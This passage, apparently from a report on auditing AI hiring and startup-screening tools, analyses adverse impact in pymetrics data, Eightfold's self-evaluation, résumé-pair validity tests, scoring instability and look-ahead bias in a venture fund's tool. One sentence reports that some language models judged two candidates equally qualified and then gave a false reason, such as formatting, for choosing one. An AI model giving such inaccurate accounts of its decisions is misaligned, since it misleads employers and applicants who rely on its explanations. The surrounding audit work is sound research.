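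The model gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a recommendation. On average, it recommended 58.2% of a position's applicants. The researchers treated the rest as rejected, because the average position drew 2,404 applications and recruiters were unlikely to look at those the model had not recommended. They had no data on whom the employers hired.

### Pooled rates and single positions

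US regulators use the term adverse impact for a gap in selection rates that is large enough to investigate. The researchers counted a position as showing adverse impact if it met two conditions. The group's impact ratio had to be below 0.8, and the gap had to be statistically significant, with a *z* of at least 1.96 in this formula:

*z* = difference in selection rates / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

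Here *p* is the selection rate of the two groups combined, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are their numbers of applicants. Suppose a tool recommends 120 of 200 white applicants (60%) and 22 of 50 Black applicants (44%). The impact ratio is 0.73 and *z* is 2.04, so the position shows adverse impact. If the tool instead recommends 11 of 25 Black applicants, the rates and the ratio stay the same, but *z* falls to 1.53 and the position passes. A position can pass because it has too few applicants for the test to detect a gap.

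Across all positions combined, the tool recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.90, well above the threshold. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published aggregate figures that also gave no cause for concern.

The results for single positions were much less reassuring. Of the 772 positions with enough data to test for Black applicants, 136 (17.6%) met both conditions. After a correction for the number of tests, 82 positions (10.62%) still did. For Asian applicants, the corrected figure was 47 of 883 positions (5.32%).

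Two invented jobs show how an average can conceal such gaps:

| | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Job 2 | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs pooled | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule, with a *z* of 2.83, but the pooled rates are identical. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, gives a similar example, in which a tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs.

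Dilution probably explains the pymetrics figures better than opposite biases cancelling out, because only four positions showed adverse impact on white applicants after the correction, compared with 82 for Black applicants. For example, if a model recommends 58% of both groups in nine of ten equally large jobs, but 58% of white and 29% of Black applicants in the tenth, the pooled impact ratio is 0.95, although the ratio in the tenth job is 0.50.

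Pooling can also produce a false alarm. Suppose a model recommends 70% of applicants for one job and 30% for another, with no difference between groups in either. If 80% of group A apply for the first job, 80% of group B apply for the second, and the rest of each group apply for the other job, the pooled rates are 62% for group A and 38% for group B, an impact ratio of 0.61. An auditor who saw only the pooled figures would report a serious disparity that exists in neither job.

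US guidelines assess selection rates job by job, so Bommasani and colleagues say that relying on pooled figures alone is improper or at least incomplete. Yet New York City's guidance for its audit law appears to let vendors merge data from many employers. Averages over smaller sets of jobs can also mislead. When the researchers averaged within occupational groups, the only average below 0.8 for Black applicants was in architecture and engineering, which had just eight testable positions. In computing and mathematical jobs the average was 0.81, but one position in six showed adverse impact on Black applicants.

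### Correcting for hundreds of tests

Testing each position separately is likely to produce more false positives than a single pooled test. If every model were fair, about one test in twenty would still pass a 5% significance threshold by chance, or roughly 39 of the 772. Some of those would not count because their impact ratio would be above 0.8, but an auditor who reported all the rest would probably be accusing some fair models.

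The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter standard that depends on how many strong results there are. It ranks the tests from smallest to largest *p*-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if only chance were at work. Each test's limit is 0.05 times its rank, divided by the number of tests. With 772 tests, the limit for the 100th smallest *p*-value is about 0.0065. The procedure finds the last result in the ranking that meets its limit, then accepts that result and all those ranked before it. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results to 5% or less.

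For an auditor who searches a vendor's whole catalogue for problems, the corrected figure of 10.62% is the better estimate. An employer that uses the tool for one job runs only one test, so it doesn't need the correction. The researchers add that the uncorrected results may matter just as much in enforcement, since a regulator can investigate a single employer.

The amount of bias found also depends on how applicants are grouped. After correction, 17 positions showed adverse impact on women and one on men, far fewer than for race. When the researchers grouped applicants by both race and gender, 43.84% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women, and 35.43% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact on Black men, compared with 25.87% for Black applicants as a whole. Part of the increase may come from the method, because the impact ratio compares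 each group with the most selected group, and the highest selection rate among many small groups tends to be higher than among a few large ones.

### Applications, applicants and missing records

Black applicants sent 39,986 applications, or 25.87% of their total, to the 82 positions that showed adverse impact on them. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one of these positions was higher, at 30.70% (36,921 people), because someone who applies for several jobs is more likely to encounter one.

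Press reports often confused the two figures. Stanford HAI gives the 26% as a share of Black applicants. The headline of Lichtenberg (2026), *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, does the same, although the article gives both figures correctly. HR Dive distinguished between them.

Neither percentage is the share of people who lost an opportunity, because the tool recommended many of the Black applicants for these 82 positions. A better measure of the harm is the shortfall, the number of additional applications that would have advanced if the tool had recommended a group at the same rate as the most selected group. For Black applicants to these positions, the shortfall was 11,513, about 7.5% of all the applications they sent. For Asian applicants it was 29,320, a larger number but a smaller share (3.75%), because they sent far more applications.

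All these figures exclude the 59.83% of applicants whose race was not recorded, largely because employers decide whether pymetrics may collect it. The researchers had no names to guess race from and did not try to fill in the missing data. They expect their figures to understate the total harm, since some affected applicants are missing and they excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race.

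That argument is sound for the number of people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low. Employers that let a vendor record race may pay more attention to fairness than those that refuse, or may be more likely to recruit in the United States. Some of the positions may also lie outside US law, since London was the most common city among applicants. The four-fifths rule serves here as a common benchmark for all of them.

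### Disparities without names or résumés

The models never received an applicant's name, race or gender, so a name-swap test would have been impossible. The vendor, pymetrics, also tried to remove bias before release, but disparities still appeared once real people applied. In an earlier study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven of its models and confirmed that the training process constrained them to avoid adverse impact.

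Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, offered two possible reasons in an interview by Smith (2026), *Q&A*. The first is that the way people play the games may be a proxy for race. Her example was a balloon-popping game that measures risk tolerance, which may look different in someone who has lived in poverty. The second is that the models learned from existing workforces, which were probably not very diverse. Bana stressed that the study has no causal evidence for either. A third possibility is that the models were fair on the data pymetrics used to check them but not on the people who later applied for a particular job. Whatever the cause, a vendor's check before release cannot replace an audit of outcomes afterwards.

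As in any outcome audit, the gaps could also reflect differences in qualifications between the groups that applied. The study cannot rule this out, because the researchers had no independent measure of applicants' quality or of the tool's validity. Under US law, adverse impact can be enough to open an investigation, but it does not prove a violation. An employer can defend the tool by showing that it measures something the job needs. Evidence that high scorers resemble current staff would be a weak defence if those staff were hired through a biased process.

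Bana advises employers to regularly let a random subset of applicants through the first stage, whatever their scores, and see how they do. This would provide better evidence. It also addresses the selective labels problem, since some applicants the tool would have rejected get a chance to show what they can do.

### Rejection by every employer

A shared vendor can also link decisions that applicants believe are separate. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models in use at more than one company. Applicants were rarely scored by the same model twice, but those who were got the same score both times. More often, different models used the same information, because pymetrics stored an applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days.

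To measure the effect, the researchers compared the share of applicants whom the tool rejected for every position with the share they would expect if each decision were independent. For someone who applies for *k* positions with recommendation rates *s*₁ to *s*ₖ, the expected probability of rejection everywhere is

(1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × … × (1 − *s*ₖ)

If four positions each rejected 41.8% of applicants independently, about 3% of people who applied for all four would be rejected from all of them. The actual baseline differs from this figure because it uses the rejection rates of the positions each person applied for. The tool rejected 10% of people who applied for four positions from all four, and 4% of those who applied for ten from all ten. Observed rates exceeded the baseline for every number of applications. However, only 522 people sent exactly ten applications, so the 4% is about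 21 people, and 84% of all applicants applied through pymetrics only once.

The researchers then applied the same calculation to the fictitious applications in the field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters. There, rejection by every firm was about as common as it would be if the firms had decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess of such rejections in the pymetrics data may therefore be specific to screening by a single vendor.

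The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Even separate employers would tend to reject the same weak candidates, so any competent screening would likely produce some excess over the baseline. A fairer comparison would follow real applicants across employers that use different vendors.

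A simulation suggests how much applying for more jobs can help. At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, which produced usable results for 939 people. Even the least successful person was recommended by 52 models. But people apply for only a few jobs, usually of similar kinds. When the researchers drew positions from a plausible set for each person, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

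### Whether shared algorithms leave more people out

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, dispute the usual conclusion that shared algorithms shut more people out of work. They point out that the number of jobs does not depend on the software. Suppose two firms with one vacancy each use the same algorithm, which ranks Ann first, Ben second and Cara third. The first firm hires Ann and rejects Ben, but the second then hires Ben because Ann is no longer available, so only Cara is left without a job. Now suppose the firms use different algorithms, one with the same ranking and the other with the reverse. They hire Ann and Cara, and only Ben is left without a job, despite coming second on both lists.

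Hedden and Raghavan therefore think that Bommasani and colleagues exaggerate the difference between a shared algorithm and a mixture by counting rejections at the first screen, since passing that screen does little for someone who doesn't get the job. They also argue that the effect on whole groups could go either way. If each available algorithm ranked all members of one group or another last, a shared algorithm would certainly exclude a group, while a mixture might not. If no algorithm were that extreme, a mixture could still exclude a whole group by accident. A shared algorithm is also easier to audit because there is only one system to examine.

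Hedden and Raghavan take two other objections to shared algorithms more seriously. One is that several independent algorithms together contain more information about applicants than one does, and the other is that they are more likely to give unproven candidates a chance. In the researchers' simulations, firms with separate algorithms hired better people than firms that shared an equally accurate one. A shared algorithm that averaged all the separate assessments did best, though the researchers concede that building one may be impractical.

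The argument about the number of jobs is persuasive, but it assumes that firms move down their lists until they fill every vacancy and that candidates apply everywhere. It also doesn't rule out the kind of harm that a bias audit looks for, since a shared tool with a moderate bias could move thousands of jobs from one group to another without changing the total or excluding any group entirely. The argument is weaker still for venture capital, because several funds can invest in the same startup, whereas two employers cannot both fill a full-time job with the same person. If the funds all used the same ranking, they could concentrate their money on the same few founders.

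Experiments with language models support parts of both positions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms decided independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, so using different models did not make the decisions independent. More accurate models also tended to make more similar errors.

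When Kim and colleagues fixed the number of jobs and let applicants choose among offers, the results were closer to Hedden and Raghavan's view. Successful applicants got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model, because the favoured candidates had several offers to choose from. With a shared model, someone who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, compared with seven times as likely when firms ranked applicants at random. This smaller advantage helps people who lack the time to send many applications. Firms fared worst with a single shared model because they hired fewer of the applicants human raters had judged best.

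Neither result shows who is harmed. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) measured how often nearly all models disfavour the same candidate. It tested ten language models with public weights, before and after post-training. The models chose between two candidates for a job, and the researchers varied the race, gender and age of one of them. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. This would happen to about 1% of candidates if each model were equally likely to favour either candidate, independently of the others. It happened to 5.6% of candidates with the base models and 17.3% after post-training.

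Most of that increase came from agreement about skills and experience, which post-trained models weighed more heavily, so some of it may reflect better judgement. But the exclusion rate also varied across groups, from 12.2% to 21.7%. It differed mainly by age, which the name-swap tests in the previous section did not vary. On average, post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones. An auditor testing the ten models separately would find that each favoured younger candidates, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points, but could not tell from those gaps how often the models rejected the same older people.

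## A vendor tests its own product: Eightfold's comparison, and whether scores track merit

The pymetrics records showed whom a tool recommended, but not whether those people were better candidates than the ones it rejected. Eightfold AI, a Californian vendor of hiring software, also has records of what employers did next. Four of its employees used them to compare the company's own model, Match Score, with nine general language models. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) concluded that Match Score was more accurate and fairer.

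### Match Score against nine language models

The test used roughly 10,000 candidate-job pairs from 2023 and 2024. Software removed names and contact details and put every résumé into a standard format. Each language model received the résumé, the job description and a prompt that listed six criteria and forbade judgements based on protected traits. The language models received no past decisions, while Match Score was trained on earlier hiring records that were not in the test. A candidate counted as a correct match if the application had succeeded, for example by leading to an on-site interview, an offer or a hire.

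The main measure of accuracy was AUC, short for "area under the curve". AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen successful candidate has a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, with a tie counting as half. Random scores have an AUC of 0.5 and perfect scores have an AUC of 1. Match Score got 0.85 and the best language models got 0.77.

To measure fairness, Anzenberg and colleagues counted a candidate as selected if a tool scored them at or above its median. The table gives the lowest impact ratio they reported for each grouping, for Match Score and five of the nine language models. F1 measures accuracy at that cut-off by combining the share of selected candidates who were successful with the share of successful candidates whom the tool selected.

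| Model | AUC | F1 | Gender | Race | Race and gender combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.753 | 0.933 | 0.957 | 0.906 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.746 | 0.997 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.749 | 0.873 | 0.718 | 0.603 |
| o3-mini | 0.76 | 0.705 | 0.938 | 0.640 | 0.647 |
| Claude 3.5 v2 | 0.77 | 0.740 | 0.919 | 0.684 | 0.624 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.710 | 0.850 | 0.809 | 0.620 |

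Match Score leads GPT-4.1 by only 0.004 in F1, much less than its lead in AUC. The median is also a lenient cut-off, since about six in ten candidates passed it. An employer that interviews one applicant in twenty needs the impact ratio among the highest scores, which the paper does not give.

GPT-4o selected 77% of Asian candidates, 69% of white candidates, 66% of Black candidates and 59% of Native American candidates, which differs from the familiar pattern of a preference for white applicants. Because the résumés had no names, the model must have responded to either a proxy for race or a real difference in qualifications. Anzenberg and colleagues attribute the gaps to "inherent bias", but concede that they cannot account for which groups apply for which jobs.

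They could have used their own data to narrow this down by comparing only the successful candidates in each group. That would have tested equal opportunity, though the result would depend on the quality of the labels. Their selection rates, which they describe as "akin to" equal opportunity, count every candidate, successful or not.

### What an outsider could check

Eightfold sells Match Score, and employers would have less reason to buy it if a general language model did the job as well. Eightfold's staff chose the data, the prompt, the cut-off and the competing models. They also tested how well each tool predicted employers' decisions, which only Match Score had been trained to do. Comparing Match Score with a language model further trained on the same hiring records would have been more informative.

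Anyone can try the published prompt on other résumés, but nobody outside Eightfold can repeat the comparison without the résumés, the outcomes and Match Score itself. Some of the published figures are also inconsistent with each other. Match Score's lowest combined ratio is 0.897, for Native American men, not the 0.906 in the headline result. GPT-4o's headline figure does include Native American men, and without them it would be 0.814, above the four-fifths threshold. Match Score has the higher ratio whether or not those men are included, but the gap is smaller than the paper suggests.

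The sample came from a much larger dataset, which Eightfold also used for a bias audit under New York City's law. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025) gives Match Score's selection rates for about 16 million applications with a recorded race. In nine of the fourteen combinations of race and gender, these rates match the paper's to a tenth of a percentage point. In a random sample of 10,000, rates for groups of this size would typically be off by a point or two, so this many close matches would be very unlikely. The paper doesn't explain them, but Match Score's fairness figures may come from the full dataset, or from a sample chosen to resemble it, while the language models' figures come from the 10,000 pairs.

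BABL AI, an auditing firm, passed Match Score, but Eightfold ran the tests. The auditors inspected documents and samples of data, interviewed staff and watched parts of the analysis. The calculations left out the 79% of applications for which Eightfold had no record of race. They were also based on scores produced without the custom job requirements that employers can set, which can change the scores. The audit covered disparate impact, governance and risk assessment, but not validity.

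The following year's audit was arranged the same way. Eightfold's *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026) reports a lowest combined ratio of 0.880, for Asian women. Race was unknown for 85% of records.

### When a recruiter's decision is the right answer

Match Score's AUC measures how well it agrees with employers' decisions, so biased labels of the kind described earlier could inflate it.

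Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job, and 40 in each group would do it well. The recruiter advances all 40 good candidates from group A but only 20 from group B, because she marks people down for career gaps. One tool copies her decisions exactly, and another gives high scores to all 80 good candidates. Measured against her records, the first tool has an AUC of 1. The second has an AUC of only 0.93, because the records count the 20 good candidates she rejected as failures. The first tool has an impact ratio of 0.5 and the second has a ratio of 1, so a buyer who looked only at AUC would choose the less fair and less useful product.

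The impact ratios for Match Score are evidence against such a crude bias by race or gender. But Eightfold measured no other traits, so the model could, for example, have learned from recruiters to reject older applicants without affecting any of the published ratios.

The score may also influence the decisions used to test it. Eightfold says its product lets reviewers see the model's output while they choose, though they are free to disregard it. Suppose a tool gives high scores to 50 of 100 applicants at random, and a busy recruiter reads only those 50 and interviews 20 of them. All 20 applicants who get interviews have high scores, compared with 30 of the other 80. The AUC is 0.81, even though the scores contain no information about the applicants. Part of Match Score's lead could come from this effect, since recruiters presumably never saw the language models' scores. Anzenberg and colleagues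 did not test for it.

### Tests in which one candidate is clearly better

Castleman cites Eightfold's paper as an example of using past hires as a standard, and criticises the practice because human recruiters also make mistakes. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* instead uses pairs of résumés constructed so that the right answer is known. Language models turned 186 job advertisements into lists of required and preferred qualifications. They then wrote a résumé with all the required qualifications, weaker versions that lacked one to three of them, and stronger versions that added one to three preferred ones. Other pairs had identical qualifications and differed only in wording and demographic cues.

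Nine models compared the candidates and could decline to choose. A valid tool should pick the better candidate in unequal pairs and decline to choose in equal ones. The table shows how often seven of the models did each. The figures for unequal pairs come from résumés written by Claude, and those for equal pairs come from software engineering jobs.

| Model | Chose the better candidate (one qualification apart) | Chose the better candidate (three apart) | Declined to choose between equals |
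|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 98% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74% | 96% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 73% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 86% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 76% | 96% |

Most models usually failed on close pairs by declining to choose, so the low figures look worse than they are. The median model chose the weaker candidate in only 7% of its failures, though Llama 3.1 8B did so in 65%. A person can review a pair that the model declines to judge, but a tool that must fill a shortlist has to break the tie somehow.

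Gemma 3 12B, by contrast, was good at spotting large differences but often reported a difference where there was none. Some models correctly described two candidates as equally qualified, then gave a false reason for choosing one, such as better formatting.

These tests cover only the easiest part of a recruiter's job, because one candidate has everything the other has and more, whereas real applicants usually have different strengths. When Castleman's test for software jobs started with real résumés from an online forum, the models chose the better candidate 9 percentage points less often on average.

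*Can AI Judge You?*, described earlier for its comparison of answer formats, built its 210 résumés the same way. For each of 14 jobs, Roy and colleagues started with a suitable résumé and removed up to three required qualifications or added up to three preferred ones. They tested four models with public weights: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B.

Removing all three required qualifications from a candidate often barely changed the models' pass/fail decisions. Nemotron shortlisted the weakened candidate less often than the original in only 2 of the 14 jobs, MiniMax in 5, GPT-OSS in 11 and DeepSeek in 12. On a scale of 0 to 100, every model's scores fell in at least 13 jobs. For one software job, MiniMax's average score dropped from 72 to 59.5, but it still shortlisted the weakened candidate every time. When the models had to mark each qualification as present or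 absent, they caught between 26% (MiniMax) and 87% (DeepSeek) of the removals.

In side-by-side comparisons, DeepSeek and Nemotron chose the stronger résumé less than half the time when it was shown first. The intended ranking of the résumés is also open to some dispute. When 15 experts compared some of the pairs, about 80% of their 186 judgements agreed with it.

### The same résumé, a different answer

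Roy and colleagues ran each résumé 20 times to allow for variation but did not report how often the answer changed. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* by scoring 572 unchanged CVs seven times with each of four models. Two were OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, and the other two, JEV and Laya, were decision models, which assign probabilities to a fixed set of answers instead of writing text.

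For each of 11 jobs, the researchers made a reference shortlist of the five CVs with the highest average scores, then counted how many were missing from a typical run's top five. GPT-6.1 Sol left out 18% and GPT-6 Luna 30%, or about one or two people per shortlist. This was partly because these models often tied several candidates around fifth place. JEV left out 3%, and Laya's answers never changed.

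As in the name swaps by Seshadri and colleagues, much of what looks like bias can be instability. When the researchers added a line with a demographic cue, such as a name or a stated ethnicity, 25% to 50% of Luna's original top five dropped out, depending on the cue, but 30% changed even without a cue. Instability can also hide bias. JEV showed small but statistically significant differences between groups, of up to 0.37 points out of 100. Luna's scores varied about eight times as much from run to run, so a difference of that size would be hard to detect. An audit of an unstable model therefore needs repeated runs of the unchanged résumés as a baseline.

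A consistent tool can still be inaccurate. Laya's AUC on a separate set of 1,759 labelled pairs was 0.52, barely better than chance. The other three models scored between 0.63 and 0.65, well below the much older language models in Eightfold's test. The gap doesn't mean newer models are worse, because AUC also depends on the candidates and labels in the test. A vendor's AUC is therefore of little use to an employer whose applicants and jobs differ from those in the vendor's test.

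Models can also change their answers when a résumé presents the same facts differently. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, wrote résumés for 102 invented candidates, then made versions with wordier text, paragraphs instead of bullet points, AI-polished prose or a garbled layout. When choosing between two candidates, six small open models changed 28.5% to 45.6% of their preferences when the presentation changed. The most accurate model, Llama 3.1 8B, identified the stronger candidate 78% of the time but still changed 29.6% of its preferences. Two keyword-matching programs changed only about 5% of theirs, partly because the rewrites kept most of the keywords, but the programs identified the stronger candidate less than half the time.

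### Valid scores, unequal rates and job-relatedness

A tool can have a good impact ratio and still rank people almost at random, as with the lottery described earlier. Unequal selection rates also don't prove that a tool is invalid. Suppose a haulage firm needs drivers with a lorry licence, and 60% of applicants from one group and 30% from another have one. A tool that selects exactly the licence holders has an impact ratio of 0.5 and makes no mistakes.

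Job requirements cannot justify disparities between equally qualified candidates. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best model in Castleman's test at identifying better-qualified candidates, but it still selected some groups more often than others when candidates were equally qualified. Across the models, white men generally had the lowest selection rates in these comparisons.

US employment law uses job-relatedness to separate these cases. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court reviewed a power company's requirement that applicants for its better jobs have a high-school diploma or passing scores on general aptitude tests. These requirements excluded Black applicants much more often than white ones, and the company had not shown that they measured the ability to do the work. The Court held that the requirements were unlawful even without intent to discriminate. Congress wrote the principle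 into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. Once applicants show that a practice causes a disparity, the employer must prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Applicants can still win if they show that the employer refused to adopt an equally useful alternative that causes less disparity.

A disparity alone does not make a requirement unlawful, since that rule would stop the haulage firm from insisting on a licence. Neutral wording is not a complete defence either, because an employer could then keep an irrelevant barrier that excludes mostly one group. The employer bears the burden of proof because it knows what the work involves and why it chose the test.

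A high AUC against past hiring decisions would be weak evidence that a screening tool's scores are job-related, as would an applicant's resemblance to current staff. Better evidence would compare scores with later job performance, as judged by people who had not seen the scores, or show that each criterion corresponds to a duty of the job. The job-relatedness defence is also weaker if the same applicant's score changes from run to run, especially near the cut-off, because random variation has nothing to do with the applicant's ability to do the work.

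One issue in *Mobley v. Workday* is whether a vendor, as well as an employer, is legally responsible for a disparity. Job-relatedness is a rule of employment law, so a fund choosing startups would not normally have to prove it, and selective labels would make it difficult to prove.

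## A venture fund's screening tool: what its developers tested and what they did not

A fund has a financial reason to find out whether its scores predict which investments will fail, even though it doesn't have to show that the scores are job-related. In October 2026, Tang, Carson and colleagues published such a test of DealsFlow, which Sapphire Capital Partners uses to screen pitches. Like Eightfold's staff, they were testing their own product, but much of their paper explains reasons to doubt the results. Most of those reasons apply to any tool that a fund evaluates on its past investments.

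### A score that is hard to raise

DealsFlow's developers wanted to stop a flattering pitch deck from earning a high score. When the model rates one of the four factual categories (market, finances, traction and differentiation), it also labels the evidence behind the rating. If neither a web page nor the company register supports the rating, DealsFlow caps it at 78 for an early-stage company, 60 for a later-stage one and 70 if the stage is unclear. A company that the model rates 85 in all six categories without finding outside support would therefore get a total of 80.3 if it is early-stage and 68.3 if it is later-stage.

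The second model call, which the developers named the "sceptic", checks for contradictions and implausible claims. It can lower ratings by up to 20 points per category but cannot raise them.

The cap doesn't apply to the founder and vision ratings, because they rest on judgement and outside sources can rarely confirm them. The founder rating therefore needs no outside evidence, although it carries the most weight and is where a bias about people would enter most directly. The sceptic can correct a founder rating that is too generous, but not one that is unfairly low. If the model underrated a founder by 15 points, the company's total would fall by 3.3 points, which could push it below the threshold for automatic rejection.

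### Investments too recent to judge

Sapphire's records covered 243 investments made between September 2015 and April 2026. By July 2026 it had written off 47 of them, but none of the 73 made in the previous two years. Those companies had had little time to fail, and Sapphire still valued 81% of them at the price it had paid. A formula that used only the year of investment would have identified write-offs with an AUC of 0.72.

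Tang and colleagues therefore based their main results on the 142 investments that were at least three years old, 43 of which the fund had written off. Among these 142, the year of investment no longer helped predict write-offs. The AUCs in the table show how well each method separated the write-offs from the other investments.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| DealsFlow with cap and sceptic | 0.71 |
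| The same model with neither | 0.68 |
| Formula using sector, stage and size of first investment | 0.64 |
| Number of factual categories with outside support | 0.61 |
| Size of first investment alone | 0.51 |

The gain in AUC from 0.68 to 0.71 is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Nearly all of it came from the sceptic, since the cap by itself left the AUC at 0.68. The developers did not test whether the rule against raising scores mattered, or whether any second opinion would have helped as much. They also scored each company only once per method, so they don't know how much a company's score would change if they ran the tool again.

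Some outcomes were still unsettled after three years. Sapphire still valued 26 of the 142 investments at the purchase price, and many of the other values were its own estimates. If those estimates follow the prices that later investors paid, as venture valuations often do, those investors' preferences also affect which companies count as successes.

### Evidence from after the decision

A fair test would give the tool only the information that existed when the fund made its decision. The DealsFlow test used the web as it stood in 2026 and current entries in the company register, which can show that a company has since dissolved. The model, GPT-6 Luna, was trained on data up to May 2026, which may also include what happened to some of the companies.

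Suppose a fund backed two similar startups in 2020. One later found a buyer, and a search now brings up articles about its customers and its market. The other closed, and its website is gone. The model finds support for the first startup's claims but not for the second's, so it scores the first higher. The test counts this as a correct prediction, although the evidence did not exist in 2020.

The DealsFlow results are consistent with such look-ahead bias. For companies whose value had more than doubled, the model found outside support for 64% of the factual categories, compared with 38% for write-offs. Early success would produce the same gap, since a startup with more customers in 2020 would have left more evidence then. Tang and colleagues say they cannot tell the two explanations apart. The amount of supporting evidence alone gave an AUC of only 0.61, so it doesn't explain the whole result.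 But the model read the same pages when it rated the companies, so hindsight could have affected those ratings too.

Hindsight also makes the benefit of the cap hard to judge. Adding the cap to the sceptic raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 for picking out companies that had more than doubled in value. But those are the companies whose evidence is most likely to have come from later publicity.

Removing later web pages would not remove what a model has already learned. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), who also ran the fourteen-model hiring test, measured this for listed companies in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*. They gave Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, its stock ticker and a date, and asked whether the share price had gone up or down that day. The model could also answer "unknown". For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when the shares soared after news of a government loan, the model gave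 "up" a probability of 99.99%. For dates after its training data ended, it almost always answered "unknown".

The model's forecasts from news headlines were also more accurate for dates when it showed more of this recall. Hiding company names only partly helps, because other details can still identify the event. Models have probably seen much less about small startups than about Kodak, but among startups, they have likely seen the most about those that succeeded.

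Bae and colleagues took more precautions when they tested DIALECTIC, the system that debates the arguments for and against investing. They used historical snapshots and date filters, and excluded more than 90% of the companies in the original data because the information was too late or incomplete. That left 259 startups, a quarter of which went on to raise a larger funding round. On the half reserved for the final test, DIALECTIC's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.24, while a random ranking would get about 0.25. This measure averages the share of selected companies that succeeded over all possible cut-offs.

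DIALECTIC did better on the half the researchers used to tune it. They also report that it matched the precision of human investors, but those investors had backed only six of the 259 startups, and two of those six succeeded. DIALECTIC and DealsFlow differ too much to attribute DealsFlow's better result to hindsight. Still, DIALECTIC's final test suggests that a tool may show little measurable skill once its developers exclude most later information.

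### The founders a fund turned down

Sapphire had already decided to invest in all 243 companies in the DealsFlow test, so the test can show how well the tool ranks funded companies but not how many good companies it would reject.

These selective labels can hide a severe bias. Suppose 100 women pitch to a fund and 20 of their companies would succeed with its money. The fund backs six of the women, and three of them succeed. It never learns that the other 17 would have succeeded too. A tool that would have rejected all 17 can get the same AUC on the fund's records as one that would have accepted them. If the fund had set a higher bar for women, the few it backed would tend to be unusually strong. A tool that gave those women high scores could look fair, however it treated the rest.

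A fund could use the public register to check which of the companies it rejects survive. This would be inexpensive but incomplete, since survival is a weak indicator of returns, and some companies may fail because the fund rejected them.

### What the DealsFlow paper reports about founder groups

Tang and colleagues do not break down their results by founders' gender, ethnicity or schooling. In the ethics statement, they write that they "did not test for disparate impact across founder groups", but they give no reason.

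The developers warn that a tool which rewards public evidence can disadvantage founders with a small public footprint, which may be related to geography, background or access to networks. They infer this from the tool's design, and the paper has no measurements to support or refute it. The founder category could have a similar effect. The model rates founders partly from web searches, so it has more material on a founder with plenty of press coverage than on an equally able founder with none.

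Errors in the evidence labels could add to the disadvantage. In a separate check of 20 new applications, reviewers found outside support for 7 of the 32 categories that the model had labelled as unsupported. If the model misses such evidence more often for little-known founders, the cap would penalise them for claims that outside sources could confirm. Sapphire sends companies with little public evidence to an analyst, which should reduce the harm. But the tool can also reject pitches automatically, before anyone reads them, and human approval of investments does not protect those founders. Tang and colleagues recommend that funds review a sample of these rejections.

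The developers would have learned little from comparing the tool's accuracy for men and women. With all 142 investments, the margin of error on the AUC was about 0.10 in either direction. If a fifth of those companies had female founders, that group would include about 28 companies and perhaps nine write-offs, and its margin of error would be about 0.2.

Other tests don't need outcome data. Once it had enough incoming pitches, Sapphire could compare how often those from different groups pass the threshold. It could also change the founders' names in old pitch decks while keeping the retrieved web pages fixed, a variation on the name-swap tests that researchers have run on language models' judgements of founders.

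### Three other tools that predict startup success

Three earlier projects also report in detail on accuracy but not on founder groups. VCBench is the benchmark of 9,000 anonymised founder profiles. *SSFF*, short for Startup Success Forecasting Framework (Wang, Ihlamur and Alican, 2024), describes a system of cooperating language models and conventional statistical models. *A Fused Large Language Model for Predicting Startup Success* (Maarouf, Feuerriegel and Pröllochs, 2024) describes a model that combines a startup's description of itself with structured data such as its age and earlier funding.

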